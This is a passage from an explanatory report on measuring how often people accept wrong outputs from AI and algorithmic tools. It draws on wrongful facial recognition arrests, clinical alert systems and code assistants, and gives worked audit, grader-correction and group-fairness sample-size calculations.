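The person who accepts an error is often not the one harmed by it, as when a judge jails a defendant because of a wrong risk score. For a group *g* affected by a tool, *e*<sub>g</sub> is the share of outputs about the group that are wrong, and *w*<sub>g</sub> is the share of those wrong outputs that the official accepts. The formula *r* = *e* × *w* still holds, but *w*<sub>g</sub> now depends on how officials treat outputs about the group rather than on how well the group can check them.

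Green and Chen (2019) tested this in *Disparate Interactions* by asking Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Some of the workers saw an algorithm's risk score. Using the score led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. An audit of the score alone would have missed the part of the disparity that came from how people responded to it. Judges have more experience, more information and more at stake than these participants did.

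Von Felten and colleagues ran an experiment with an AI whose errors were skewed in one direction. They asked 46 people in the UK to decide from a list of symptoms whether a patient had a cold, flu or dengue fever. Participants read beforehand that colds are extremely common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. For each of 120 cases, they answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

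Half of the cases came with advice from a model trained on equal numbers of each disease. The other half came with advice from a model trained mostly on dengue cases, which diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was wrong exactly half the time and only the pattern of errors differed.

| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong | 58% | 75% |
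| Switched to the correct answer when the advice was right | 55% | 12% |

By this measure, people accepted fewer errors from the biased model, giving up a correct answer 25% of the time instead of 42%. They seem to have noticed that it kept suggesting dengue. They also rejected most of its good advice, so they avoided over-reliance but heavily under-relied on the model.

The results for participants' choice of disease are less reassuring. Advice from the biased model doubled the odds that participants chose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced model. As the session went on, participants using the biased model also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice on a case. People can give too little weight to how common each disease is (base-rate neglect), and the biased model appears to have made this worse.

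That second effect weakens the first. The measure in the table's top row covers only cases in which the person started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Someone who has picked up the AI's habit and writes "dengue" unprompted did not start with the right answer, so the case is not counted. A team that measured reliance this way could see a lower *w* while its users were learning to make the tool's mistakes by themselves.

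The researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plans, and they did not compare groups of users or patients. A tool that wrongly flags one group of people too often could teach officials to suspect that group, but this is only an analogy. If the analogy holds, asking officials for their own opinion first would protect that group less and less over time.

### Arrests after a false match

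Police use of facial recognition shows how a tool's errors combine with a lack of checking. The software compares a photo of a suspect with a database and returns the faces that look most similar. If one person committed the crime and a search returns ten people, at least nine of them are innocent of it. Because the software returns so many wrong candidates by design, safety depends almost entirely on whether officers reject them.

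Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match, beginning in 2019. Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented some of those people. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes another man, who was jailed in a cheque fraud investigation by police in Florence, Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports what appears to be a further case, in Jacksonville, Florida. That makes at least 15 publicly known cases, and probably 16.

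Other counts differ. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the number of documented cases at nine or more. The true number is probably higher than any of these counts, because police do not always disclose that they used the software.

Kimberlee Williams's case shows how an accepted error can be passed on without any mention that it came from software. Someone posed as account holders to withdraw money from bank branches in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the culprit to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties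 were told only that the culprit was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case.

Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail. According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives compared the photos by eye and did not check where she had been, although her social media posts showed Oklahoma locations. They also did not investigate an unfamiliar name on a fraudulent cheque.

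The checks that police skipped in other cases were just as basic:

- **Appearance.** Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect. None of this matched the person police were looking for.
- **Location.** In at least four cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, police apparently did not ask whether the person could have been in the right city or state.
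- **Physical evidence.** In the case of Nijeer Parks, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

Police did some checks, but these were not independent of the software. In at least seven cases, officers put the matched photo in a line-up and a witness picked it out. The software had selected that face because it resembled the culprit, and the other faces resembled the culprit less, so a witness could easily repeat the software's mistake. An officer comparing the match with the culprit's photo by eye could easily repeat it for the same reason.

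This also happened when a department appears to have followed its own rules. In Trevis Williams's case, a New York police reviewer chose the match and the victim then identified Williams from six photos, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. The suspect was an Amazon delivery driver, but police did not contact Amazon. The department disputes that it has made false arrests based on facial recognition.

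It is unclear how common this practice is. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* reports on an investigation which found that 15 of 23 departments with detailed records had arrested people based on a match with no independent evidence. *w* can't be calculated from this figure because it is a share of departments, not of matches. The figure also covers arrests of people who may have been guilty.

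### Why most of those arrested were Black

Most of the people in the known cases were Black, including all three misidentified in Detroit|. It does not follow that both *e* and *w* were higher for Black people, because the number of wrongful arrests in a group also depends on how often police search for suspects from it:

wrongful arrests = searches × *e* × *w*

If police ran three times as many searches for suspects from one group, that group would suffer three times as many wrongful arrests even if *e* and *w* were the same for everyone.

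There is some evidence of a gap in *e*. Yu and Wessler cite several studies that found more false matches for people of colour, women, the young and the old. However, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. How much this helps depends on which algorithm a police department uses and how clear its photos are.

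Better field evidence comes from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. FAS reports that federal regulators found higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. When staff believed the false alerts, they harmed customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they searched. The regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

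There is no evidence of a racial gap in *w*. Police made the same kinds of omission with white people, including Kimberlee Williams and Robert Dillon, whose whereabouts they also apparently failed to check. Officers may still check less when the suspect is Black, but these cases cannot show whether they do, because nobody has published how many false matches officers rejected for each group.

Detroit is one of the few places where even a rough rate can be calculated. According to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, its police ran 100 searches in 2023, one of which led to Woodruff's arrest. That is an accepted-wrong rate of at least 1% of searches, although with a single case the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. After a legal settlement, Detroit stopped letting officers request an arrest warrant based only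 on a match and a photo line-up. This change addresses *w* directly and would help every group, whatever the cause of the disparity.

### A hospital alarm with similar sensitivity across groups

Some deployed tools perform about equally well for most groups. CHARTwatch, an early-warning system, estimates which patients on a hospital's general medical wards are likely to die or need intensive care. In *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) compared its performance by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood, using data from roughly its first year and a half of use. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flagged, was broadly similar across these groups.

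The system's specificity, the share of patients without the condition that it correctly left unflagged, was lower for the oldest patients, so they received more false alarms per patient. The researchers had no reliable data on race or language, so they used the racial make-up of each patient's neighbourhood as a rough substitute for race. That method could hide a gap between individual patients.

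In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model*, Byrd and colleagues (2023) tested a deterioration score from Epic, a medical-records software supplier, at eight hospitals in the American Midwest. Measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the score, but Byrd and colleagues note that Epic did not report its performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. Such omissions seem common. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, a paper on a competing score, states that developers had not tested most scores in use on important subgroups.

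Staff can respond differently to two groups of patients even when a tool is similarly sensitive for both. The hospital introduced CHARTwatch with a standard procedure for reassessing flagged patients. Afterwards, the share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether staff should try to resuscitate them, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. The share did not change significantly among other patients. Staff may have been catching up on conversations they had neglected to have with homeless patients. It would be more worrying if false alarms had prompted those conversations, or if staff had pressed homeless patients harder than others to forgo treatment.

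Death rates did not differ significantly between groups after the change, but the groups were too small for this to be very reassuring. Colacci and colleagues could compare how often the system was wrong about each group, but they had no data on how clinicians engaged with the alerts. They therefore could not compare how often staff acted on a false alarm or were reassured when an alert was missing.

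## How can accepted-wrong outcomes be measured in a live product?

A team can measure accepted-wrong outcomes by randomly sampling outputs that users accepted and rejected, then having reviewers check which were correct. Product logs aren't enough because they record what users accepted but not whether it was correct. Reviewing is slow and expensive, so teams also use cheaper signals such as planted errors, later corrections and AI graders. Each of these misses some errors or counts things that aren't errors.

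### Why the acceptance rate misleads

As the upgrade example showed, a rising acceptance rate can hide a rise in accepted errors. If *c* is the share of right outputs that users accept, then:

acceptance rate = *e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *c*

A product logs the left side of this equation but none of the three quantities on the right. Suppose a tool produces 100,000 outputs in a month and users accept 80% of them. The next month they accept 82.2%. The table shows two possible explanations for the increase, with *c* fixed at 84.4%.

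| | *e* | *w* | Acceptance rate | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10% | 40% | 80.0% | 4.0% |
| Next month, if the tool improved | 5% | 40% | 82.2% | 2.0% |
| Next month, if users checked less | 10% | 62.2% | 82.2% | 6.2% |

The dashboard looks the same in both cases, but accepted errors halve in one and rise by more than half in the other. According to *How to Be Wrong*, acceptance measures whether code looked plausible enough for a developer to press Tab, which inserts the suggestion.

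A company can also raise the acceptance rate without changing the tool's answers or its users' habits. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a model that predicts which suggestions a developer will reject, so that the product can hide them and interrupt developers less. If the product above hid 10,000 of the 20,000 outputs that users would have rejected, the acceptance rate would rise from 80% to 88.9%, but users would still accept every error they accepted before.

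### A worked audit

The team randomly samples 1,000 accepted outputs and 1,000 rejected ones from the first month. Reviewers check each one against the source documents, a test or a later outcome.

| | Outputs | Sampled | Wrong in sample | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80,000 | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 4,000 |
| Rejected | 20,000 | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 6,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | | 10,000 |

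The three rates follow directly:

- *r* = 4,000 / 100,000 = 4%
- *e* = 10,000 / 100,000 = 10%
- *w* = 4,000 / 10,000 = 40%

The team knows from its logs that users accepted exactly 80% of outputs, so the uncertainty in *r* comes only from the 5% error rate estimated from the accepted sample. The standard error of *r* is 0.8 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.55 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 2.9% to 5.1%, which means users accepted roughly 2,900 to 5,100 errors that month. The 95% intervals are 8.8% to 11.2% for *e* and 33% to 47% for *w*.

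The accepted sample is enough to estimate *r*, but a team also needs to check rejected outputs to explain it. If only 10% of rejected outputs had been wrong, *e* would be 6% and *w* would be 67%, which suggests that users have trouble spotting errors. If 80% had been wrong, *e* would be 20% and *w* would be 20%, so users would be catching most errors from a poor tool. *r* would be 4% in both cases.

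The team must also weight the two samples by the number of outputs they represent. Pooling them without weights gives 350 errors in 2,000 outputs, or 17.5%, which overstates *e* because rejected outputs make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the total. For example, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) oversampled risky translations from Pali, and a panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of the sample. After weighting, the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%.

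An equal split between accepted and rejected outputs is simple but not the most efficient. With 1,600 accepted outputs and 400 rejected ones, the same 2,000 reviews would narrow the interval for *r* by about a fifth and the one for *w* slightly, with almost no loss of precision on *e*. These calculations assume that the team draws outputs individually. Checking 20 outputs from each of 50 users gives less precise estimates than checking 1,000 individually drawn outputs, because one user's outputs tend to resemble each other.

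Reviewers make mistakes too, and they are most likely to miss the errors that users missed. Suppose they find every error in the rejected sample but only 80% of those in the accepted one. The true number of accepted errors is then 5,000, so *r* is 5% and *w* is 45%. The confidence interval doesn't account for these missed errors, and a larger sample wouldn't fix the problem. If reviewers can't see whether the user accepted an output, that decision at least won't influence them. A second reviewer can also check part of the sample.

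The audit also shows why simple tests for excessive acceptance can fail. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, note that researchers have no agreed normal acceptance rate. Some call acceptance excessive when it exceeds the system's accuracy, and others when users accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. This product passes both tests, because users accept 80% of suggestions from a system that is 90% accurate, and they accept 40% of wrong suggestions compared with 84.4% of right ones. They still accept 4,000 errors a month.

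### When researchers know the user's first answer

Laboratory studies can record people's answers before showing them the AI's, which lets researchers separate the errors a tool caused from those users would have made anyway. An audit can't make that distinction. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures based on that first answer.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept a correction:

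RAIR = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to its answer / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people resist a wrong suggestion:

RSR = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept their answer / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

RAIR and RSR would both be 100% for someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations from the AI, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, so people missed most chances to correct their own mistakes. When the AI highlighted the words that led to its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9%, while RSR hardly changed.

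Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI start with the same answer, because nobody can tell whether the AI influenced the result, so 1 − RSR usually differs from *w*. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. A person starts with the right answer to 60 of them and keeps it in 42 cases, so RSR is 70%. On the other 40, the person already agrees with the AI's wrong answer and keeps it. The person ends up with 58 of the AI's wrong answers, so *w* is 58%, but the AI changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 18 cases. *w* includes every error that enters the records, while the harm done by the AI's advice is limited to those 18 cases.

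Neither measure explains why people follow the wrong advice. They may follow the AI too often overall, or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these problems by comparing four scores:

- *R*₀ is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it.
- *R* is the best score possible when choosing case by case with the available information.
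- *B* is the score people actually achieve.
- *R*<sub>m</sub> is the best score possible while following the AI exactly as often as those people did.

They then divide the shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*<sub>m</sub>) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*<sub>m</sub> − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

For example, suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 50 routine cases and 30% of the 50 unusual ones. Always following it gets 60 cases right (*R*₀), and following it only on routine cases gets 80 right (*R*). The doctor follows it on 40 routine cases and 20 unusual ones, and gets 64 right on average (*B*). With the same 60 acceptances, the doctor could have got 76 right (*R*<sub>m</sub>) by following it on all 50 routine cases and 10 unusual ones. Reliance loss is (80 − 76)/(80 − 60), or 20%, and discrimination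 loss is (76 − 64)/(80 − 60), or 60%. Persuading the doctor to trust the AI less would recover at most four of the 16 lost cases, and recovering the other 12 depends on recognising which cases are unusual.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In this framework, over-reliance means following the AI too often overall, not accepting a particular error. The framework also requires an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could have known, which is hard to get when every case is a different text, so Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds for *R*.

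In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people were asked to decide before they saw the AI's advice. Users of live products seldom do this, because it means doing the work twice, and someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug may have no first answer. Even when a first answer is recorded, the tool may already have influenced it. In the disease experiment by von Felten and colleagues, participants began to favour the biased model's diagnosis before they saw its advice.

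In a small random sample of cases, a product could ask users for their own answer before showing the AI's. This would be easiest where professionals already record their own judgement. The team would still need adjudicated labels to tell which answers were wrong. Without them, it can calculate only what *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the user moves to the AI's answer. Like the acceptance rate, the switch fraction rises when users accept more of the AI's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong.

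### Planted errors, reversals and reports

Other methods give up some of the audit's coverage to save time or money.

| Method | What it sees | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | *e*, *w* and *r* | As long as reviewing takes | Reviewers miss some of the errors that users missed |
| Planted errors | *w* for the kinds of error planted | Almost none | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
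| Later reversals | Accepted errors that someone finds and fixes | Often weeks or months | Some changes fix nothing, and some errors never come to light |
| User reports | Errors that users notice and report | Unpredictable | Reports depend on how many people use the product and who bothers to complain |
| AI graders | Likely errors in any output the grader can read | Minutes | The grader makes its own systematic mistakes |

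Measuring *w* takes less work with planted errors because the team already knows each one is wrong. If users accept 80 of 200 planted errors, *w* is 40%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The audit needed 2,000 reviews for the same precision. As in the laboratory experiments, though, the team can't calculate *r* without a separate estimate of *e*.

The result also depends on which errors the team plants. Suppose users accept 10% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones. If half of the planted errors are subtle, the test gives a *w* of 35%. If 80% of the tool's real errors are subtle, the true figure is 50%. A team can correct for this by auditing the tool's output to find how often each kind of error occurs, then weighting the planted errors to match.

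Planting many errors can also change the user behaviour being measured. Users would hardly notice 200 errors added to the 10,000 that the example tool makes. But if a tool made only 100 errors in 100,000 outputs, the same 200 would triple its error rate and might make users more careful. Laboratory studies often raise the error rate much further. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but chose the cases so that half of its advice was wrong. In a live product, the team must also stop planted errors from doing harm, as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts.

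Reverted code, reopened support tickets and corrected records can reveal errors that neither the user nor a reviewer noticed at the time. But people also change things that weren't wrong. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. About 36% of the later commits that changed agents' code were bug fixes, compared with about 33% for human code, and more were improvements or new features.

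Among lines that someone later changed, the median time to the change was about 40 days, so an industry measure that counts only changes within two weeks would have missed more than half of them.

The unit of counting can matter even more. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody changes. In that project, 91% of the added lines were later changed, but only 1% of the pull requests were.

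*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same researchers, tested how much such choices affect the conclusions. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people changed code from Devin, an agent designed to work autonomously, sooner than human code. Only three did after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, which was no more than randomly shuffled labels produced. A team that uses reversals should therefore decide what counts as one before looking at the results.

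The number of reversals can fall even as accepted errors rise. Suppose that, within 90 days, users reverse 30% of the 4,000 accepted errors in the audit example and 1% of the 76,000 right outputs they accepted. Of the 1,200 + 760 = 1,960 reversals, 39% corrected no error, and 2,800 accepted errors remain hidden. If accepted errors then rise to 5,000 but users become less likely to discover them and reverse only 20%, total reversals fall to 1,000 + 760 = 1,760.

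User reports have the same problem, and they usually come without a count of total uses. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and counted those that three language models all classified as involving over-reliance. The number rose as AI spread, which could happen even if each use became safer. Reports are more useful for finding types of error that the team didn't know to look for.

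### AI graders

An AI grader can judge every output in a product, but its raw error count can be far off. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader's reliability with two numbers: *q*₁, the share of right outputs it marks right, and *q*₀, the share of wrong outputs it marks wrong. Suppose *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 70%. In the audit example, 95% of accepted outputs are right, so the grader marks 0.9 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 87% of all accepted outputs right. It marks the other 13% wrong, when the true figure is 5%.

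Tracking the raw score over time doesn't solve the problem. If the true share of wrong outputs doubled from 5% to 10%, the grader's figure would rise only from 13% to 16%. If the team knows *q*₀ and *q*₁, it can recover the true share with a standard correction:

share right = (share graded right + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here, that gives (0.87 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 95%. The team has to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ by comparing the grader with human reviewers, which adds uncertainty. If the team used its 1,000 human-reviewed accepted outputs for this, the 95% margin on the share of wrong outputs would be about 3.2 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. The human verdicts alone give a margin of 1.4 points, so this grader makes the estimate worse. A grader with a *q*₁ of 99% and a *q*₀ of 90% would reduce the margin to about 0.8 points. When errors are rare, it matters most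 that the grader seldom marks a right output wrong.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same kind of data differently. In the simplest version, the AI grades everything, humans review a random sample, and the team corrects the overall AI score by the average difference between the AI and human verdicts in that sample. Suppose the grader flags 13% of all accepted outputs. In a sample of 1,000, it flags 130 and humans find 50 errors, a difference of 8 percentage points. The team subtracts those 8 points from 13% and estimates an error rate of 5%. This estimate remains valid even if the grader is poor, because the team controls which outputs humans review.

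How many human reviews the grader can save depends on *R*², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human reviewers' (this *R* is unrelated to the score used by Guo and colleagues). To match the precision of *n* human reviews, a team still needs at least *n* × (1 − *R*²) of them. In the example, matching 1,000 reviews would take at least 850 with the weaker grader, whose *R*² is about 0.15, and 270 with the stronger one, whose *R*² is about 0.73. If a grader is reliable on some types of output but not on others, Kim recommends concentrating human reviews on the types it grades badly.

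Kim's method needs a fresh human sample each time. Lee and colleagues' correction can reuse older human labels when the share of wrong outputs changes, as long as *q*₀ and *q*₁ stay the same. These values may change after an update to the tool, because the new version may make different kinds of mistakes.

A grader can also agree with humans often and still miss many errors. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) validated its grader on equal numbers of answers the grader had marked right and wrong, which two people labelled without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. This design includes enough flagged answers to study, but the team must reweight the results to match the shares of passed and flagged answers in real use. In the audit example, if the grader passed 76,000 of the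 80,000 accepted outputs and 2% of those it passed were wrong, it would have missed 1,520 of the 4,000 accepted errors.

Graders, both AI and human, also disagree about what deserves a pass. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) audited an AI system that had graded 40 chat-based exam attempts. Two AI judges re-read the finished transcripts, and each agreed with the original grades only about a third of the time. The deployed system had instead built up its grade turn by turn. The researchers attributed the disagreement to this difference in method because one judge used the same model as the original grader. When the two researchers regraded ten cases themselves, one was noticeably stricter than the other. A team in this position needs to define an error more clearly before it tries to improve its grader.

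### When users adopt part of an answer

Acceptance is harder to measure for open-ended text because a user can keep one paragraph of an answer, rewrite another and delete the rest. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) measures reliance as the share of characters in the final essay that the AI suggested. This works for copied text, but it misses AI ideas that people put into their own words.

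Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, looked for subtler traces of AI influence in the writing of 47 people who completed two tasks about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared each response with the suggestion for that task, whether or not the writer had seen it. The responses written without a suggestion provided a baseline for how much two texts about the same story normally resemble each other, which they might otherwise have mistaken for AI influence.

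| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Writer didn't see it | Writer saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Grammatical structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

The rise in similarity of meaning was not statistically significant, and the rise in shared vocabulary was borderline. Most of the effect came from the task in which the AI gave a full answer rather than an outline. People who never saw the AI's text had a baseline score of 0.642 for similarity of meaning, so a high score can be normal even without seeing it.

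These scores measure adoption, which Welzel and Vincent distinguish from over-reliance. They had checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so participants had no known errors to accept. In a real product, similarity wouldn't separate good adoption from bad. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, one of them false. A user who drops only the false claim and a user who drops only a true one may produce texts that look equally similar to the AI's, but only the second text contains an accepted error.

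Reviewers can instead divide the answer into claims, judge each one and check whether the false ones remain in the user's final text, even if reworded. *e*, *w* and *r* then apply to claims, and the team should report them that way, because the rates for whole answers can be much higher. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 23% of five-claim answers contain at least one error. *Between the Commits* (2026) scored the separate parts of coding agents' responses and found at least one inaccurate part in 23.0% of responses from Claude and 21.6% from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AI graders did most of the scoring, and a human researcher checked 400 of their verdicts. The study didn't record which of the inaccurate parts developers believed, so a team would still have to trace false claims into the finished work to estimate *w*.

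## How can a gap between groups be told apart from chance?

To tell a real gap from chance, a team needs enough labelled outputs from each group, and a random sample of all traffic seldom contains enough from a small group. The team also has to choose which gap to measure, because the same tool can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. Often the team doesn't know which users belong to which group, and for some decisions nobody ever learns whether the tool was right.

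### What an average hides

Suppose one group makes up 5% of a chatbot's traffic and its error rate rises from 5% to 15%, while everyone else's stays at 5%. The overall error rate becomes 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 15% = 5.5%. The group's error rate has tripled, but the overall rate has risen by only half a percentage point. In an audit of 1,000 random outputs, the 95% margin of error on the overall rate is about 1.4 percentage points, so the team would probably not notice the increase.

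An average can also change greatly when little has changed for the people it originally covered. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a model that estimates patients' risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, report that in the model's first year staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number rose to a monthly median of 136, because the hospital had started to use the model on a much broader population. Among patients like those it was first used on, the number was 22.

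### How many outputs to label

The number of labelled outputs needed from each group, *n*, depends on the two error rates that the team wants to tell apart, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

| Error rates to tell apart | Labelled outputs per group |
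|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | about 140 |
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,200 |

If the smaller group supplies 5% of traffic, a team that samples at random has to label about 44,000 outputs to get 2,200 from that group. It could stop at about 26,500 if the smaller group has the 7% error rate, because it would already know the larger group's error rate very precisely. Sampling each group separately takes only 4,400 labels, 2,200 from each group.

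A gap in the wrong-acceptance rate, *w*, takes more work to find, because only wrong outputs count towards it. Telling a *w* of 40% from one of 50% takes about 385 wrong outputs per group. At an error rate of 5%, the team would have to label about 7,700 outputs per group to find that many, unless it plants the errors itself.

The same difficulty affects comparisons of clinical models' sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model flags. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares two racial groups with only 43 and 31 hospital readmissions. If the model caught about half of the readmissions in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 23 percentage points. The researchers also ran the same models under different numerical settings to see whether the audit's verdicts held. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval included the 5-point limit changed,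 while the other 43 verdicts stayed the same.

Some groups are too small to test. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated that if a system rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for a test to show that it was treated worse, even if all of them were rejected. For small groups they recommend a Bayesian interval, which remains usable when the normal approximation fails. With 4 errors in 20 outputs and no prior information, such an interval for *e* runs from 8% to 42%.

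Readers can easily mistake a result like that for a pass. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a 15-percentage-point gap built into the data in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends reporting an untestable group as unresolved, then collecting more data, merging it with similar groups or protecting it with a rule that doesn't depend on statistical significance.

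A common shortcut, reporting a gap only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, also wastes data. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when a direct test of the difference is significant. LinkedIn's live system for measuring racial gaps uses this shortcut, as Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. With 2,200 outputs per group, it would detect the difference between rates of 5% and 7% only about half the time, compared with 80% for the direct test.

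Very large samples create the opposite problem. With a million labels per group, a difference between 5.0% and 5.1% is statistically significant, but few people would act on it. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance that the team sets in advance. Suppose the observed gap is 4 points with a standard error of 0.8. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 4 − 1.645 × 0.8 = 2.7 points, which establishes a breach of a 2-point limit but not of a 3-point one. Failing to establish a breach of the 3-point limit doesn't show that the gap is acceptable, since the upper bound is 5.3 points.

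### Which gap?

Error rates of 1% and 3% differ by 2 percentage points, and so do rates of 20% and 22%. But one group's error rate is three times the other's in the first pair and only a tenth higher in the second. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for ratios because a difference doesn't reflect how common errors were to begin with.

Ratios are unstable when errors are rare, because a few errors more or less in the better-served group can double or halve them. They also depend on whether the team counts errors or right outputs. Narla (2026) explains in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. A team that applied this rule to right outputs of 97% and 99% would get a ratio of 0.98 and pass the tool, even though one group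 has three times the other's error rate. Publishing both groups' rates avoids this problem, because readers can then work out either measure.

Which kind of error matters most depends on what people do with the output. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) give several hospital examples in *KAISEN*. If a readmission score decides who gets extra support after discharge, the gap in missed cases matters most, because a false alarm mainly wastes resources. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they recommend comparing missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, since staff learn to ignore alarms when there are too many. False alarms from a score for the risk of death can do direct harm by prompting premature conversations about end-of-life care.

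The size of a gap also depends on the model's threshold for flagging someone. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that raising the threshold nearly eliminated the gap in false positives, while the gap in missed cases grew towards its maximum. A model that flags very few people raises few false alarms in any group, so the gap in false positives is small.

Some gaps arise even when a model is as good as it can be. The table shows an invented illness score that puts everyone at either 60% or 10% risk. These risks are correct, so the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups. The hospital flags everyone at 60%. The only difference between the groups is that more people in group B are at 60% risk.

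| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (60% risk) | 200 | 500 |
| Flagged but not ill | 80 | 200 |
| Ill but not flagged | 80 | 50 |
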